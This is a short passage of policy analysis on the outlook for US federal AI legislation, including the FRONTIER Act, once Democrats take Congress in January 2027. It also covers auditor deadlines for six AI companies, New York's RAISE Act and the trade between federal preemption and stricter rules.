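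Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, including the July version of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two House committees. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and Democratic committee chairs will decide which ones get a hearing. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three strongest proposals.

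The six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, and the White House expects minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of that month. If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their powers. The industry therefore has a reason to accept stricter federal rules than it wanted in 2025 in exchange for preemption, and the states' defenders have less reason to hurry.
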